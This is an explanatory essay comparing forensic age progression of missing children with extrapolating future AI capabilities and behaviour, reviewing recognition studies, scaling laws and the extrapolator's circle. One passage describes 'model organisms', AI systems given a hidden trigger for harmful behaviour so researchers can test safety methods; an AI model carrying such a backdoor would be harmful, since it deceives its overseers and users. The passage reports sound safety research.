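# Trusting Extrapolations of How a System Will Look After Further Development

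## What is extrapolated, and from what

Extrapolation is prediction about a case outside the observed range, such as a later age, a larger machine or a later date. Forensic artists extrapolate when they draw the present face of someone who vanished years ago. AI developers and governments extrapolate when they estimate what an AI system will be able to do, or how it will behave, before anyone has built it. In both fields, people act on the prediction before they can check it against the actual person or system, so they need other reasons to trust it.

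Age progression produces an image of how a missing person may look now, such as a child who disappeared at age 5 and would now be 20. The artist has a photograph from the year of the disappearance and perhaps some pictures of parents and siblings. *An overview of the latest developments in facial imaging* (Stephan, Caple and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to produce the adult face. A sketch artist works by judgement, using the relatives' photographs as a guide. Software changes the face by a computed amount, based on either the average pattern of ageing or a growth path tailored to the individual. Investigators then publish the image and hope that somebody recognises the person.

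Suppose a company plans to train a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. The largest training runs use so much computing power that the company wants some idea of the result before it starts. Its researchers therefore train small versions, measure them, and estimate what the large one should achieve. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an interview about research at a leading AI company, describes the purpose of such experiments as reducing uncertainty before anyone commits the computing power.

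Both cases have a source, which is what people have observed (the photograph, the small models), a rule of growth, which describes how the source changes with age or size, and a target, which is what they want to know about. An extrapolation can fail at any of these points. The photograph may be blurred, or the artist may apply a growth pattern that fits other children better than this one. Vague targets are a particular problem for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Much of the 69-year gap comes from how the survey worded the target.

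Interpolation is safer than extrapolation. With photographs at 5 and at 15, an artist who draws the child at 10 has an observation on either side, and the two together limit how far wrong the drawing can be. Beyond the last photograph there is no later observation to limit the estimate, and rules that fit the observed years equally well can give different predictions. A five-year-old who is 110 centimetres tall and grows 6 centimetres a year would, on a straight line, reach 200 centimetres at 20. Most people would reject that estimate because they know that growth stops, which they learned from people who have already grown up and not from this child's record. The same prediction can thus be an extrapolation for one child and lie well within the range of what is known about people in general.

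### The average case and the individual case

What we learn from other people is mostly averages, and an average can be very precise while the prediction for one person stays rough. Suppose researchers measure how much some distance on the face grows between ages 5 and 20 in 400 people, and find an average of 12 millimetres with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 3. The uncertainty in the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, here 0.15 millimetres. The prediction for one missing child will still typically miss by about 3 millimetres. Measuring another 40,000 people would make the average more precise but barely improve the prediction for the child. Information about the child's own family or features might help, which is why artists ask for pictures of relatives. The size of the error in millimetres doesn't establish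 whether a stranger could recognise the face, and in 2018 Stephan and colleagues knew of no study that had used recognition to test age progressions by sketch artists.

AI forecasts can also be right about an aggregate and wrong about a particular case. A curve fitted to many models may describe the overall trend well but mispredict the next model. The average score on a thousand test questions may match the forecast even though the one ability that worries a government appears earlier than predicted.

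### The terms used for AI, and three routes

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model; "compute" on its own is shorthand for computing resources in general. *Training loss* measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It depends on the probability the model assigned to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. If that probability were always one in four, the loss would be the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39; at one in three, it would be about 1.10. Developers often report *perplexity* instead, which would be 4 in the first case and 3 in the second. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates the loss, or another score, to model size, the amount of data or compute.

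Most people care less about loss itself than about *downstream tasks*, such as answering questions or writing code. They measure success at these with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Every benchmark has a maximum score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions one where AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached saturation fifteen months later. A saturated benchmark is a poor basis for extrapolation because a model that has just reached the maximum gets the same score as a far more capable one.

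Forecasters of AI take three routes, which the table sets beside age progression.

| | Source | Rule of growth | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age progression | A childhood photograph, pictures of relatives | Average or individual pattern of facial growth | The person's face now |
| From smaller models to larger ones | Loss or scores of small models | A scaling law | Loss or scores of a model with more compute |
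| From past dates to later ones | The best scores to date | The trend over time, continued | The best score at a later date |
| From tested behaviour to later behaviour | Conduct in tests | An assumption that the conduct carries over | Conduct after release, or conduct of a later model |

Extrapolating from small models to large ones comes closest to a controlled experiment, because the developer can keep the method fixed and vary only the size. A trend over time lacks this control because it combines the effects of spending, hardware and new ideas, any of which can change pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.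 Extending the earlier trend would have underestimated later scores.

Behaviour is even harder to extrapolate, because honesty and obedience have no obvious unit to plot on a curve, and researchers often work with stand-ins. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes "model organisms", which are simplified AI systems given a deliberate flaw, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, so that researchers can test safety methods on them. It compares them to the mice with induced diseases that medical researchers use to test treatments. The comparison is a good one, and it raises the old dispute over how well results in animals carry over to humans.

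### The extrapolator's circle

*Evading Causal Disanalogy* (LaFollette and Shanks, 1996) argues that findings in mice or rats carry over to humans only if the causal processes in the animal resemble those in humans in the respects that matter. To be confident of that, researchers would already have to know a great deal about the human processes. They were supposed to get this knowledge from studying the animal, so the evidence that would justify trusting the animal would also make it less useful.

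Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), named this problem the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a schematic version in which a cause X produces an intermediate state Z in population A, and Z produces an outcome Y. To extend the finding to population B, a researcher would want to check that X produces Z and Z produces Y there too. But a researcher who has confirmed both links has learned from B alone that X leads to Y, and no longer needs the evidence from A.

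LaFollette and Shanks argued that even if rats and humans have often agreed in the past, we still need to ask about causes. Suppose that rats and humans had responded alike to 80% of the chemicals tested so far. The next chemical would have an 80% chance of agreement only if the earlier ones were representative of it, and chemicals that look alike can act very differently. In one set of tests, rats developed tumours from 35 of 65 aromatic amines, a single chemical family. One form of benzopyrene causes cancer in several species, while another form, with the same rings arranged differently, causes none.

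This seems right as a warning about new kinds of case, but it doesn't show that a track record is worthless without a causal account. Success across many dissimilar chemicals would be some reason to trust the method on the next one, and more reason than success within one family of chemicals.

Steel's own reply does rely on causes, but on fewer than the circle appears to require. In his method, comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the chain of stages from cause to effect in the source, where they can experiment freely. They then compare source and target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ, preferably at a late stage through which every effect has to pass. If the two match there, any earlier differences evidently did not matter, so researchers don't need to trace them.

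Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxin had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also carried hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer by itself, and no one could ethically run the experiment that would settle the matter. Toxicologists therefore had to work out which rodent was the better guide to humans. Trott reviews Steel's evidence in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species, but in the second phase mice broke the poison down very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in a dish also showed the same kind of mutation found in living rats. Researchers could therefore tell that the rat was the better guide without following the whole process in a human body.

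The reply works for aflatoxin, but it has limits that matter a good deal for AI. One is that it gives the direction of an effect but not its size. As Russo (2009) sets out the argument in *Comparative process tracing*, it shows that a cause at work in the source also promotes the effect in the target, provided that at least some members of the target population have the mechanism intact. A developer deciding whether a model will pass some danger threshold needs to know the size of the effect.

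The method also requires a lot of knowledge. Reiss (2017) objects in *Against External Validity* that biological and social mechanisms are often too complicated to work out even in the source. The inner workings of large AI models are at least as hard to trace, and without knowing the stages of a mechanism, a forecaster cannot say at which stages a small model and a large one are likely to differ.

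Khosrowi's objection is more fundamental. In the aflatoxin case, both the exposure and the cancers had already occurred in humans, and the open question was whether one had caused the other. But policy makers usually want to know what will happen when they do something for the first time. Khosrowi gives the example of a scheme to hand out free bed nets against malaria, which worked in one region because people hung the nets over their beds. People elsewhere might use them for fishing. Before the nets arrive in a new region, nobody can tell from that region's statistics which will happen, because nobody there has a net yet. A model that hasn't been trained yet is in the same position, since it has no late stage to inspect.

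Khosrowi suggests partial checks. Researchers could test the insecticide on mosquitoes from the new region and ask residents what they would do with a net. An AI developer can likewise train small models with the new method, or stop a large run partway and examine the unfinished model. These checks are worth having, but extrapolation saves less work as the checks get closer to the real thing. To examine a half-trained large model, for example, a developer must already have done half the training.

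### Where faces and AI systems differ

The circle is a much smaller problem for age progression. Nobody can inspect the missing child at 20, but an artist can learn how faces change from the many other people photographed both as children and as adults, because a shared biology governs how faces grow. Reiss distinguishes predictions about the same system at a later time from predictions about a different system, and a grown child is plainly the same system. The next AI model is generally a different system, because its developers start a new training run, often with new methods. There is also no population of finished models of its size from which to learn how such models turn out.

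Changing the methods can break a rule that used to be true. Steel calls an intervention structure-altering when it changes the process that the rule described, and cites an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed two rice crops a year instead of one. At first the project made nearly everyone better off. Then landowners found that rented harvesting machines suited the tighter schedule better than hired workers did, and the poorer villagers lost wages, an effect that even someone who understood the village perfectly before the project could have failed to predict.

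Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, this stage took up 90–99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, and pretraining compute was a reasonable guide to ability. It has become a worse guide as developers have come to rely on later stages of training and on data generated by other models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but adds that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model skills such as writing code and solving science problems. So even if a scaling law for loss held exactly, a forecast of the finished model's abilities based on it could be badly wrong.

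Khosrowi's account of how two populations can differ helps to sort these changes. The mildest difference is in the value of a variable, as when a developer uses ten times the compute, and a fitted formula can handle that. A new mix of training data may change the numbers in the formula, so that each extra unit of compute has a larger or smaller effect than before. A new training stage adds a causal step that the earlier models never had, and no amount of data on those models will show what it does.

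The evidence we extrapolate from is also less certain for AI than a sharp photograph of a child at 5, because a model's test score depends partly on how much computing the testers allow during the test. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so the same models would have looked incapable with a smaller allowance.

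An AI developer can train dozens of small models, change one thing at a time, and compare the forecast with the finished large model soon after training ends, whereas the artist works from one photograph of one child and may never learn how accurate the drawing was. Forecasts of more distant milestones lack this advantage. Sarma and colleagues note that research on when artificial general intelligence will arrive has no resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's stated probabilities.

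## How age-progressed faces are made and how accurate they are

Researchers can test age progressions on people who are not missing. They collect childhood photographs from adult volunteers, ask forensic artists to age them, and have strangers compare the results with the volunteers' adult faces. The old photograph itself serves as what forecasters call a no-change baseline, because using it amounts to predicting that the person still looks the same. Police already have that photograph, so an age progression is useful only if it adds something, and on the evidence so far it mostly doesn't. Erickson, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Undergraduate Artists With No Training in Forensic Art*, report that no peer-reviewed study has found people better at recognising someone from an age progression than from an outdated photograph.

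### How artists make the image

Artists start from growth norms, which are the average sizes of facial features at each age. Much of this knowledge comes from dental surgeons. *Parental reference photos do not always improve the accuracy* (Provenzano, Lampinen and colleagues, 2020) gives nose width as an example. In boys of European descent, it averages 28.39 millimetres at age 5 and 32.57 at age 12, an increase of about 15%. An artist who ages a boy from 5 to 12 might therefore widen his nose by 15%.

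Different parts of the face grow by very different amounts, so enlarging a child's picture is not enough to age the face. *A guided manual method for juvenile age progression using digital images* (Liu and Wilkinson, 2020) reproduces growth figures for North American children. Between ages 1 and 18, nose height increases by about 70% and face width by 39%, but the gap between the inner corners of the eyes increases by only 19%.

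Liu and Wilkinson base a procedure on such figures and illustrate it by ageing a photograph of a girl from 7 to 14. The artist sharpens the photograph, closes the mouth if it is open, and measures eleven distances on the face in pixels. The width of the iris, which changes little during childhood, is used to convert pixels to millimetres. According to the norms, the average girl's nose is 40.7 millimetres high at 7 and 49.1 at 14, a ratio of 1.21, so the artist stretches this girl's nose from 79 pixels to 95. The artist repeats the calculation for the other distances, then moves the girl's own eyes, nose and lips to their new positions and stretches the rest of the face to fit. The remaining steps, such as defining the jawline and removing baby fat, depend on the artist's judgement.

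The norms are less certain than their precision implies. In the North American figures, a boy's nose is 28.9 millimetres wide at 5 and 31.6 at 12, so an artist who used them would widen it by 9% instead of 15%. The same figures show the lower face growing 14% in height between age 6 and adulthood, while a Brazilian study found 29%. Liu and Wilkinson suspect several causes, including differences between populations, camera effects and errors in placing the measuring points.

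Even with perfectly accurate averages, a prediction for an individual child can be wrong. Provenzano and colleagues cite a study of children in their early teens in which boys' lower jaws grew by an average of 2.1 millimetres a year, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If growth rates follow a bell curve, about a third of boys fall outside the range from 0.9 to 3.3 millimetres a year. An artist using the average to age boys' faces by three years would add 6.3 millimetres to every jaw. If each boy keeps to his own rate, one who grows one standard deviation more slowly than average would gain 2.7 millimetres, and one who grows that much faster would gain 9.9. The artist would be wrong by 3.6 millimetres in both cases.

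The timing of growth adds to the error. In *Simulation of facial growth based on longitudinal data* (2019), Koudelová, Hoffmannová and colleagues scanned Czech children's faces every year and found that growth peaked between ages 11 and 12 in girls and between 11 and 13 in boys. Children reach this spurt at different ages, so an artist with a single photograph of a 12-year-old may not know how much of it is still to come.

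To get beyond averages, artists ask relatives whom the child resembled, and collect photographs of those relatives both at the age when the child disappeared and at the age the child would be now. If a five-year-old had her grandmother's nose and her father's ears, the artist may draw her at 20 with the nose and ears those two had at that age. This method has some support. In studies that Provenzano and colleagues cite, raters found siblings more alike than unrelated people, and children looked more like their parents than like similar-looking strangers. But family resemblance changes with age, so a likeness at age 5 may not last. In one of these studies, parents thought their newborns looked more like the mother, and saw more of the father as the children grew, especially in boys.

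The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, has made age progressions since 1989. In *'We want to show who they are'* (2018), Colin McNally, who supervises its forensic artists, describes most of the work as drawing and digital painting. Before the artists release an image, they show it to the parents, who may point out a missed scar or an unlikely hairstyle. This is a sensible check on details, but the parents have not seen their child as an adult either, so their approval is not evidence that the prediction is right.

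Many artists also build the face partly from photographs of other people, a technique called compositing. Donato, Treglia and colleagues used it in a 2026 pilot study, *Forensic age progression for missing person investigations*. They classified the shape of each feature in the childhood photographs, such as the eyebrows and the tip of the nose, and searched online collections for adult features of the same shape. They cut these out and placed them on separate Photoshop layers, then matched the colours, softened the edges and evened out the skin and lighting. Liu and Wilkinson repeat the standard advice to take only small portions from five or six different people so that nobody can recognise a donor.

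An age-progressed face looks like an ordinary photograph, which is both an achievement and a weakness. The artist may have good evidence for the distance between the eyes and almost none for the jaw, yet both look equally definite.

### Recognition from old photographs and from age progressions

An old photograph is a better alternative to an age-progressed image than one might expect, because viewers evidently make some allowance for ageing on their own. Provenzano and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bruck, Cavanagh and Ceci asked people to match yearbook pictures with photographs of the same people 25 years later. Former classmates got 49% right and strangers got 33% right, when guessing would have given 10%.

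Early tests found no evidence that age progressions help people recognize missing children. *Research Raises Questions About Age Progression Photographs of Missing Children* (2009), a University of Arkansas press release, describes experiments with four children whose photographs had been aged from 7 to 12. Participants who saw the aged images were no better at picking out the real 12-year-olds. *Depicting the Missing* (Lampinen, Miller and Dehon, 2012) reports a test that was more like a real search. Participants studied mock missing-child posters, then looked through many photographs of 12-year-olds and pressed a key whenever they saw a child from the posters. The posters showed a child at 7, at 12, or at 7 beside a professional artist's progression to 12. Participants did best with the photographs taken at 12, and adding the progression to the photograph taken at 7 gave no significant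 benefit.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested NCMEC's age progression of Jaycee Dugard, who was kidnapped at 11 and held for 18 years. NCMEC published the image while she was missing. When she was found in 2009, ABC News' *Jaycee Dugard Looks Like the Image Forensic Artists Created* (2009) quoted NCMEC's president calling the image and her actual face "remarkably similar". Yet the researchers found no significant difference between recognition from this image and from the outdated photograph. A single face can't settle much, but the result shows why a striking side-by-side comparison is weak evidence. Someone who sees the two adult pictures together naturally looks for similarities and rarely asks how well the childhood photograph would have done.

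Except for the Dugard image, those experiments covered a gap of five years. Provenzano and colleagues tested gaps of eight and fifteen years. Eight white adults, four of them women, supplied photographs of themselves and of both their parents at ages 5, 12 and 20. Professional forensic artists (four according to the methods section, eight according to the abstract) then made 32 images, four of each volunteer. They based two images on the volunteer's photograph at 5 and two on the photograph at 12, and had the parents' photographs for one image in each pair. The researchers also found a foil for each volunteer, a different person who fitted the same general description.

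In the first experiment, 102 students rated how similar each age progression was to the real 20-year-old (the target) and to a different person (the foil), on a scale from 1 to 7. They found images aged from 12 to 20 somewhat more like the target, with an average rating of 4.22 against 3.80 for the foil. Images aged from 5 to 20 without the parents' photographs scored about the same for the target (4.08) and the foil (4.03). Those made with the parents' photographs looked less like the target (3.48) than the foil (3.77).

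In the second experiment, 487 students saw a picture and chose which of two photographs, the target or the foil, showed the same person. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Picture shown to the viewer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Current photograph, age 20 | 92.7% |
| Outdated photograph, age 12 | 88.0% |
| Outdated photographs, ages 5 and 12 together | 84.2% |
| Age progressions made without parents' photographs | 60.4% |
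| Age progressions made with parents' photographs | 58.3% |
| All age progressions from 12 to 20 | 65.1% |
| All age progressions from 5 to 20 | 53.6% |

The outdated photographs did better by more than 20 percentage points, and photographs taken at age 12 did almost as well as current ones. Using the parents' photographs made no difference to progressions from age 12 to 20, but it made progressions over the longer gap worse, and viewers of the resulting images did no better than chance. Provenzano and colleagues had expected the parents' photographs to help, and suggest that the artists may have relied on a family likeness that faded as the child grew.

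The researchers also separately scored the answers that students gave with 90–100% confidence, reasoning that confident people are the most likely to call the police. They added five points for each correct answer and subtracted five for each wrong one. Outdated photographs averaged 7.05 points, and the two types of progression averaged 2.00 and 2.31. So the advantage of the old photographs does not come only from better guesses by unsure viewers.

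The experiment used only eight faces, all the volunteers were white, and the artists had no pictures of siblings or grandparents, which they often have in real cases. The viewers were also strangers to the volunteers. A former neighbour or schoolfriend might see past an artist's mistakes, and Provenzano and colleagues say that researchers should test this, but most images in real cases go out to strangers. These limits would also have to favour the old photograph very heavily to explain a gap this large.

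Provenzano and colleagues do not want police to stop using artists. They point out that an individual image can be very accurate even when the average image is no help, and some images in real cases do look very close to the person who was found. But an investigator has to decide whether to trust an image before anyone finds the missing person, and cannot tell from the picture whether it is one of the accurate ones.

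### Why an added image can do harm

A poor age progression can make a missing person harder to recognize even when the old photograph appears next to it. In *Age-progressed images may harm recognition of missing children*, Charman and Carol (2012) used an online program to age the pictures, and showed participants the outdated photograph, the progression or both. Participants then looked for the missing person among faces of young adults. Those who had seen both pictures did worse than those who had seen only the outdated photograph. They missed the right person more often and also picked out more of the wrong people, according to HuffPost UK's *Psychologists Suggest Deep Flaws in Latest Search Strategy for Madeleine McCann*.

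Charman and Carol's explanation is that participants seemed to accept any face that resembled either the old photograph or the age progression. A missing person should resemble both the photograph and a good progression, so the second picture ought to narrow the search. But if ten people in a crowd could pass for the grown-up child in the photograph, and eight others resemble the progression, accepting either resemblance raises the number of candidates from ten to eighteen.

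This fits psychologists' finding that people struggle to match strangers' faces, even from recent photographs. Provenzano and colleagues cite a field study in which supermarket cashiers accepted an identity card showing someone who looked similar to the person presenting it in more than half of trials. To match strangers' faces across many years, people probably rely on features that change little, so an artist who alters one of those features replaces a correct clue with a false one.

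The software in Charman and Carol's experiment is now old, and Lampinen and colleagues found no such harm when they showed professional artists' age-progressed images next to outdated photographs. The safest conclusion is that adding an age-progressed image did not help in these tests, and that a bad one can do harm.

### Better measurements without better recognition

The evidence against age progression is weaker when researchers measure faces instead of asking people to recognise them. Koudelová and colleagues made 522 three-dimensional scans of 87 children, following one group from age 7 to 12 and another from 12 to 17. They calculated an average growth trajectory for each sex and applied it to each child's earliest scan. The predicted faces differed from the real ones by an average of 1.7 to 2.0 millimetres. In every group the predicted faces were more accurate than the unaged ones,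 by 2.7 millimetres for the younger boys, 2.0 for the older boys, 3.0 for the younger girls and 1.1 for the older girls.

This is evidence that growth follows a pattern, but the researchers tested the rule on the same children they had derived it from, which tends to make a rule look more accurate than it is. They note that the largest errors were at the edges of the face, which matter less for recognition than the eyes and nose. They did not test whether anyone could recognise the predicted faces.

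The two kinds of result are compatible. Much of the error in an unaged face comes from growth that nearly all children share, such as a longer face and a more prominent nose. A growth model corrects for this, which reduces the error measured in millimetres. But viewers already know that children's faces get longer, so the correction may tell them little. To pick one 20-year-old out of several, they need the features that distinguish this person from others of the same age, and average growth contains no information about those.

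The pilot study by Donato and colleagues is the most encouraging recent test with human viewers. A forensic anthropologist age-progressed photographs of two women to 25 without having seen them as adults. The researchers handed out the images at a scientific congress and asked 105 people to find the women among those present. For one woman, 79.1% named the right person, 3.8% named the wrong one and the rest gave no answer. For the other, 54.3% were right and 24.8% were wrong, so nearly a third of those who named someone were mistaken.

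The anthropologist had photographs of the women at 15 as well as at 5, which makes these numbers less impressive than they first seem, even though picking a face out of a crowd is harder than choosing between two photographs. In the Czech scans, girls' faces changed little after 14 and practically stopped growing after 16, so most of the growth had already happened by the later photograph. Donato and colleagues did not test how well viewers would do with the photographs at 15 alone. They treat the viewers as strangers to the two women, but both women were affiliated with the university that organised the congress, so some viewers may have known them. There were 105 viewers but only two faces, and the large difference between the results for the two suggests that a third could have come out quite differently. The researchers describe the work as a source of hypotheses.

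### How much depends on the artist

Two artists working from the same photograph produce different age-progressed faces, so age progression is not a well-defined calculation. Erickson, Lampinen and colleagues (2016), in *When age-progressed images are unreliable*, had eight artists age the same eight people and asked 85 participants how similar the artists' versions of each person were. Participants rated the versions as more similar when the age gap was shorter and when the researchers hid external features. Hair is an obvious source of disagreement, since growth norms can't predict hairstyles.

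Liu and Wilkinson wanted to reduce this variation with their step-by-step method. They gave five practitioners a photograph of a boy aged 3 and asked for images of him at 6 and at 13. The practitioners' starting measurements of the height of his nose in the photograph ranged from 54 to 73 pixels, probably because the bridge of a three-year-old's nose is flat and its upper end is hard to locate. From these measurements, they predicted noses between 72 and 101 pixels high at age 13. His real nose at that age measured 65 pixels, so all five predictions were too long. The practitioners also drew different jawlines, lips and eyebrows, for which the method gave no measurements.

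Liu and Wilkinson judged the results with three commercial face-recognition systems, which score the similarity of two faces from 0 to 100. The images of the boy at 6 averaged about 75 against his real photograph, and those of him at 13 averaged about 29. The longer age gap lowered scores far more than the choice of practitioner, which made no significant difference overall. This result and the recognition tests both suggest that a long age gap is the best available warning sign of an inaccurate image.

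Training seems to help artists avoid making the face look like someone else, though it may not improve the likeness itself. Erickson and colleagues (2023) compared eight professional forensic artists with four art students who had never studied facial ageing. All of them aged photographs of people from 12 to 20, and 42 participants rated the results on a seven-point scale. Both groups' images averaged 4.30 for similarity to the real adult, just above the midpoint of "neither similar nor dissimilar". The professionals' images looked less like the wrong person, scoring 3.17 against 3.88 for the students'.

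That difference matters because a useful image must rule out other people as well as resemble the right one. The difference may partly reflect drawing quality, since another group of participants found the professionals' images much more photographic, and a detailed face is easier to tell apart from a stranger's. The statistical evidence for this explanation was only marginal. Professional training did not bring the images any closer to the real adult.

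Blending several artists' versions of the same person into one face may be an easy way to reduce the variation. Liu and Wilkinson report that this improved results in an earlier study by Lampinen and colleagues. Averaging should cancel some of the artists' individual mistakes, but it would leave any mistake they all make, such as the five noses that were too long.

### Images made by AI

General-purpose AI tools have made age progression available to anyone with a photograph. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Generating adult face from Class 4 photo* (2026) reported that police in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh had used an AI-aged version of a school photograph to help trace a woman missing for five years. A constable had made the picture with ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Hindustan Times' *When old photos weren't enough, a UP constable turned to AI* (2026). This is a single success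 with no count of failures, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

Most systematic tests of AI images don't measure whether the public would recognize the person. *Face Time Traveller* (2026), a paper on one such system, gives a reason. It describes comparisons with real photographs as often unreliable, because researchers have few pairs showing the same person at both ages. *AgeBooth* (2025) does use such pairs. It started from photographs of people at 45, generated faces at 15 and 75, and used software to measure their similarity to real photographs at those ages. This is a reasonable test of whether identity is preserved over long gaps, but starting from a mature face is much easier than predicting how a five-year-old will grow.

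Similarity scores also depend on the software. In Liu and Wilkinson's comparison, Amazon's system gave one practitioner's image of the 13-year-old a score of 56, while the next best image scored 30. Face++, another of the three systems, ranked the same image last. A developer who reports one system's score has therefore not shown that another system, let alone a person, would rate the image similarly.

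*The Aging Multiverse* (2025) describes a system that turns one photograph into several older faces, each reflecting a different life, such as one with heavy drinking, weight gain or years of strong sun. Because nobody knows how a missing person has lived, several faces show some of the uncertainty that a single picture leaves out. On a poster, however, they could worsen the problem that Charman and Carol found, because each additional face brings its own set of lookalikes. The paper reports a test on 12 celebrities, in which human viewers judged apparent age, preservation of identity and overall preference. An image model may well have been trained on photographs of celebrities at older ages, an advantage it would not have with a missing child.

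No one seems to have repeated Provenzano and colleagues' experiment on artists' images with AI images. It would need real childhood photographs of unknown people, a foil for each, and a group of viewers who see only the old photograph. Until someone runs it, the realism of AI images is no reason to trust them more than an artist's. That realism could even make viewers too confident.

Police can also give a photograph to face-recognition software instead of showing it to the public, and here simulated ageing has produced a small gain. *Child Face Age-Progression via Deep Feature Aging* (2020) shows a leading recognition system failing to match children with their own earlier photographs as they grow. *Finding Missing Children* (2019) reports a partial remedy, which adjusts the numbers the software uses to represent a face, without drawing a new face. On a standard set of photographs of people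 at different ages, the adjustment raised the accuracy of the system's top-ranked match from the no-change baseline of 94.91% to 95.91%.

Investigators can sometimes identify a person without predicting how their face has changed. Sharbat Gula was 12 when a photographer took her picture in a refugee camp in Pakistan in 1984. Eighteen years later, researchers confirmed her identity from the pattern of her irises.

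### The record in real cases

NCMEC's artists made more than 6,500 age progressions between 1989 and 2018. In 2025 they made 187, according to NCMEC's *2025 Impact Report*. They update each child's image every two years until the child turns 18, and every five years after that. Some images project a face across far more years than researchers have tested. Forensic Magazine's *Missing Since 1997* shows an image, released in June 2026, of Sabrina Aisenberg as she might look at 28, based on a photograph of her at five months. Liu and Wilkinson note that age progression is especially hard for children under 3, whose features have barely developed.

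NCMEC's overall recovery rate has almost nothing to do with age progression, though supporters often cite recoveries as evidence that the images work. Boing Boing (2009), for instance, introduced the work of NCMEC's artists by mentioning a 97% recovery rate for all missing children reported to the organisation. In 2025, 29,013 of 32,167 cases (90%) ended in a recovery, and 92% of all cases involved children who had run away. NCMEC makes progressions for children who have been missing for more than two years, and most missing children are home long before then. Even if all 187 images had led to recoveries, they would account for well under 1% of the total.

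A more relevant figure is that about 900 children whose faces NCMEC had age-progressed had been recovered by 2009. ABC News described the images as "instrumental" in those recoveries, while Boing Boing wrote only that the children had returned safely and that their images had appeared on television and milk cartons. The difference matters because a child may be found for other reasons while an image is in circulation. Dugard's image was in circulation when she was rescued, yet ABC News gave more of the credit to a police officer who became suspicious of her kidnapper. Measuring the effect of the images would require knowing how many children were found because somebody recognised the progression, and how many of them would have been found with the old photograph anyway.

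In some cases the image clearly played a part. Aric Austin's father abducted him in 1981, when he was not quite two months old. Twenty-one years later, an investigator looking into fraudulent birth certificates recognised his driving-licence photograph from an age progression. A customer in a car-parts shop recognised Joseph Carson, missing since the age of 3, from an image on a screen there. These cases show that a progression can work, even over two decades, but not how often it does. We can compare a progression with the real face only when someone finds the missing person, and newspapers have little reason to print the comparisons that look bad. If only one in a hundred of the 6,500 images were strikingly close, there would still be 65 of them.

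Defenders have a better argument, which is that a new picture, accurate or not, gives news outlets a reason to return to an old case. Ernie Allen, then NCMEC's president, told ABC News that the goal was to keep the case alive after the media had moved on and the police had run out of leads. NCMEC's *20 Years of Not Knowing* (August 2026) used a new image of Trenton Duckett, who vanished at 2 and would now be 22, to renew his father's appeal. The laboratory tests don't measure this benefit, because every participant in them looks at the picture.

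An age-progressed image could in principle make up for a poor likeness by attracting more attention. Suppose that people who come across the missing person recognise them 2% of the time if they have seen the old photograph and 1% if they have seen the progression. The progression would still produce more correct tips if it reached more than twice as many people. Nobody appears to have measured whether it does. An organisation could also use the new image to get the story published while asking readers to study the old photograph, although Charman and Carol's results suggest that readers would find it hard to ignore the new one.

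Another reply is that an age progression serves only as a lead. Police can check a tip with fingerprints or DNA, so the image does not have to meet a court's standard for proof of identity. NCMEC presents its images as leads, for example in *New Image Seeks New Leads in Search for Terry "Trey" Boswell* (2026). The argument is sound but incomplete. Charman and Carol agree that missing a real child is much worse than reporting the wrong person, and would accept more false reports in exchange for more correct ones. Their participants, however, made more false reports and fewer correct ones. NCMEC's statement that a new image brings in new leads in virtually every case did not reassure them, because an image that resembles many strangers would do that too.

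A false lead can also point to a real person. In January 2010, the US government published an FBI image of how Osama bin Laden might look, based on photographs more than a decade old. Gaspar Llamazares, a Spanish member of parliament, recognised parts of himself in it. The FBI admitted that its artist had found a photograph of Llamazares on the internet and used it for the hair and some other features. The advice about five or six sources is meant to prevent artists from taking too much from one source, as this artist did. Llamazares said he would be afraid to travel to the United States.

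## How to test an extrapolation before relying on it

Researchers could test age progressions because they already had photographs of the volunteers as adults. Other extrapolations can be tested the same way, by making a forecast without knowing the outcome and then comparing the two. Meteorologists developed many of the methods because they issue forecasts every day and soon learn whether they were right. A forecaster first defines the target and how to measure it, then records the forecast and its uncertainty. Next, the forecaster chooses a baseline and holds back cases beyond the range used to build the rule. The final steps are to score the forecasts and repeat the test on enough independent cases.

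### Defining the target and recording the forecast

A testable forecast names the model, the benchmark and the test conditions, including how many attempts and how much computing the model is allowed. Without these details, people could disagree afterwards about whether a forecast came true, as with a prediction that the next AI model will be "much better at programming".

The measurements must also be accurate. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) describes a 1986 US congressional study in which the richest 0.5% of families appeared to have raised their share of the country's wealth from 25% to 35% in twenty years. The survey had recorded one respondent's wealth as $200 million instead of $2 million. Correcting that figure lowered the later share to 27%, so most of the apparent rise came from that one error.

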